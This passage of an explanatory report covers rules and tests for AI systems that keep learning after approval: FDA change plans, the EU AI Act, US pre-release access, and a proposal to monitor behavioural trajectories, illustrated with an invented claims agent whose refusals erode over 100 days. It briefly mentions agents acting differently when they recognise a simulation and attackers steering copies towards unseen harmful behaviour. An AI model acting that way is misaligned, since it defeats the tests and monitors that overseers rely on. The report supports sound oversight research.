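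The experiments were also short. Sun's longest sessions had 20 tasks, and Zhao's longest runs had 800 steps. None of the studies tracked both an agent's harmful skills and its refusals over months of ordinary work.

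## Rules and tests for AI systems that change after approval

Most safety rules assume that the product people use is the one its maker tested. If a system keeps learning, somebody has to decide which of its changes require a new test. US medical device law and the EU AI Act both let developers set out certain changes in advance. The US government's arrangement for the most advanced general models focuses on their release.

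### Planned changes to medical devices

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

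In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, explain how they will retrain and test the device and what results a new version must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. The guidance covers both changes that people review and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency wants limits on the range of automatic updates and an estimate of how often they will happen, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

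Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its hospital monitor to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects 95% of real emergencies on a fixed test. The company can release a new version that detects 96%, but not one that detects 93%. If the company also wants the monitor to predict emergencies an hour ahead, which the plan doesn't mention, the company will probably have to apply for approval again.

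The manufacturer will therefore likely need a new application if it makes a significant change outside the plan, or makes a planned change without following the agreed methods. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The FDA issued the current guidance in August 2025. It still sets out when a change requires a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

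This approach suits a device with a narrow job, because its maker can list the likely changes and measure their effects. It is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that manufacturers must verify a device again after a design change, but a generative system may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without a distinct change that triggers this check. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 suggests regular benchmark tests, clinician reviews of sample outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* says manufacturers may also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product.

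These checks are only suggestions, as the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so nobody has tried the checks on an approved product.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance and included in the technical documentation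 don't count as substantial modifications. Providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so a new assessment need not involve an outside tester.

Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will become its later inputs as it continues to learn. For example, a hiring system that rejects everyone from one school gets no data on how they would have done in the job, so learning from its own results could reinforce the bias.

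The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendments changed only the dates they specifically mentioned (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*), so Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act, appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the provider's duty to carry out the assessment and the requirements to be checked are both in the postponed part, so Article 43 will have little practical effect on learning systems before the later dates.

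The European Union's July 2026 amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Article 15 and other requirements for some regulated products, if existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

### Government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

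A planned release triggers access. It is unclear whether a large update to a released model, or a memory that an agent has built up at work, would count as one. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework.

### What continual learning does to rules about finished models

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a Lawfare analysis, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) asks how rules for finished models would work if every user's copy kept changing. He acknowledges that his predictions are speculative, because no lab had released a general-purpose model of this kind when he wrote.

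The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If models gain skills through use, the computing power used in their original training becomes a less reliable guide to what they can do. This matters most for models just below a threshold, since those above it are already covered.

Audits before release also become less useful, since a model that passed a test on biological weapons might learn more about them at a pharmaceutical company. Wilf-Townsend expects there would be "at least as many models as there are users", which he thinks could end regulation based on models.

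Deciding who is responsible for harm would also be harder. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent who caused the change may know little about AI, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer fully controls the model. Rules about how AI companies develop models also become less effective, because important changes may happen after a model leaves the company.

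Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspections of individual copies, and rules on how developers let their models change. The rules look the most practical, because a developer can build the same limits into every copy. They would resemble the FDA's change plans, but nobody can list in advance everything a general office agent might learn. The developer would first have to find out how the agent tends to change.

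### Testing where a system is heading

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose a way to do this. A trajectory here is the path that a system's behaviour takes as it gains experience. Their proposal has five main steps:

1. Before release, testers measure what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The researchers call the combination its behavioural profile. Testers must also take account of its tools, permissions and stored facts, since a memorised password can matter a great deal without changing the system's general abilities.
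2. Testers put several copies through long periods of simulated experience. The tasks can come from a script, from simulated users who react to what the copy does, or from the copy's own choices. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the copy's review of its own work.
3. At regular intervals, testers pause the learning and measure each profile again. Pausing prevents the copies from learning from the tests, as the imaginary CodeBot might. The results show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each one is.
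4. Testers use these records to train a monitor, a program that forecasts a copy's future profile from its present state and the experience it is about to have. The monitor must also estimate its own uncertainty and flag signs that someone is steering the copy towards harm.
5. After release, the monitor follows the copies in use. Developers can limit how much a copy learns between checks, and can build in circuit-breakers that pause or reverse its learning when the monitor gives a warning.

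Pacchiardi and colleagues would also keep today's output filters. But developers adjust those filters to the version they release, so a filter may block work the system has since learned to do properly, or miss a new kind of failure.

The proposal is mostly untested. The researchers cite one early example of a monitor, from Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up in its context window. Predicting the behaviour of a system that works for months and has a lasting memory would be much harder.

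### An office agent after 10 and 100 days

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle claims. The agent's weights are fixed, but its memory carries over from day to day. Before release, the developer runs 20 copies through 100 simulated days and saves each copy's memory every ten days.

At release, after day 10 and after day 100, testers pause the learning. They give each copy new claims, 200 improper requests (such as paying a claim with a forged receipt) and a test of its skill at attacking computer systems. They set two conditions in advance:

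- **Full retest:** learning stops and every safety test is repeated if the average refusal rate falls below 95%, or if average attack skill rises at least 10 points above its level at release.
- **Return to an earlier version:** if any copy refuses fewer than 90% of the improper requests, the developer restores its last saved memory that passes.

Here are some invented results:

| | Release | Day 10 | Day 100 |
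|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled correctly | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Improper requests refused, average | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| Improper requests refused, worst copy | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Attack skill, out of 100 | 20 | 22 | 31 |

The agent passes on day 10. The worst copy's score of 95% is not concerning, because if all 20 copies had a true refusal rate of 97%, the lowest score would average about 95% by chance.

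By day 100, the agent meets both conditions for a retest, and the testers have to return the worst copy to an earlier version. Going back to day 10 might erase much of what it had learned about claims, so they look for a later version of its memory that passes. If the copy kept failing once it began to fail, they can find the last passing version in at most four tests by repeatedly halving the range.

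Suppose the failures begin around day 60. The developer could release the agent on the condition that each copy stops learning after 50 days' worth of claims and resumes only once it passes a new test. Counting claims would be better than counting days, since a busy office might get through 50 simulated days' work in a week.

Some events should trigger a test regardless of the count. These include a new underlying model, a new tool or permission, a memory from another copy, a different kind of work, and a forecast that the copy will soon cross a limit.

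Existing rules might not catch the day-100 failure. A plan like the FDA's could catch the failure if it set a minimum refusal rate. The EU rule would apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that settles motor claims probably isn't one. Under the US framework, a change in one office's memory presumably wouldn't count as a new release.

### Cost, copies and privacy

Pacchiardi and colleagues give no cost figures. In the example, 20 copies that each handle 40 claims a day for 100 days would process 80,000 claims. At an assumed 50 cents per claim, this would cost $40,000, not counting the tests. A large developer could easily afford this once but would have to pay again for each new model and each substantially different job.

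The number of copies in use is a bigger problem. If 10,000 offices each had their own agent, giving every agent the 200 improper requests daily would take 2 million requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every change, so they want to forecast behaviour.

A small simulation can miss rare failures. If one copy in 100 becomes unsafe, there is an 82% chance that all 20 simulated copies will stay safe, yet about 100 of the 10,000 offices would get an unsafe agent. The developer would need to simulate about 300 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

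Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring also threatens privacy. Forecasting an agent's behaviour requires information about its state, including its memory, and a claims agent's memory may contain customers' medical and financial details. The insurer could run the monitor on its own computers and report only the scores, but outside testers would then struggle to work out why a score had fallen. If users run the agents on their own machines, the developer may be unable to monitor the agents or restore an earlier version.

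### Whether simulated experience matches real use

Simulated customers may be more predictable than real ones, and simulated fraudsters less inventive. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation.

Even a realistic simulation could fail to predict a system's later behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where tiny initial differences can grow until long-range forecasts are useless. Suppose two copies of a system differ by 0.1 points on a safety test and the gap grows by 5% a day. The gap is still under 0.2 points after 10 days, but about 13 points after 100. If it instead shrank by 5% a day, it would almost disappear. The researchers therefore recommend learning methods that make small differences shrink.

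A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and every simulated copy might settle into a harmless one. Good results therefore can't rule out a dangerous pattern, although a single bad result is enough to show that one exists. An attacker could look for experiences that lead to a pattern the testers never saw.

No one knows how often these problems affect real agents, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to start finding out with today's systems. Methods that the FDA is considering for medical devices could help, including tests on real patients' past data and shadow deployment, in which a system runs alongside normal work without affecting it. An insurer could similarly let a copy of its system learn from 1,000 past claims and compare its profile with those of copies that had handled 1,000 simulated claims. If the profiles differed substantially, the simulation's forecast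 for day 100 would deserve little trust.
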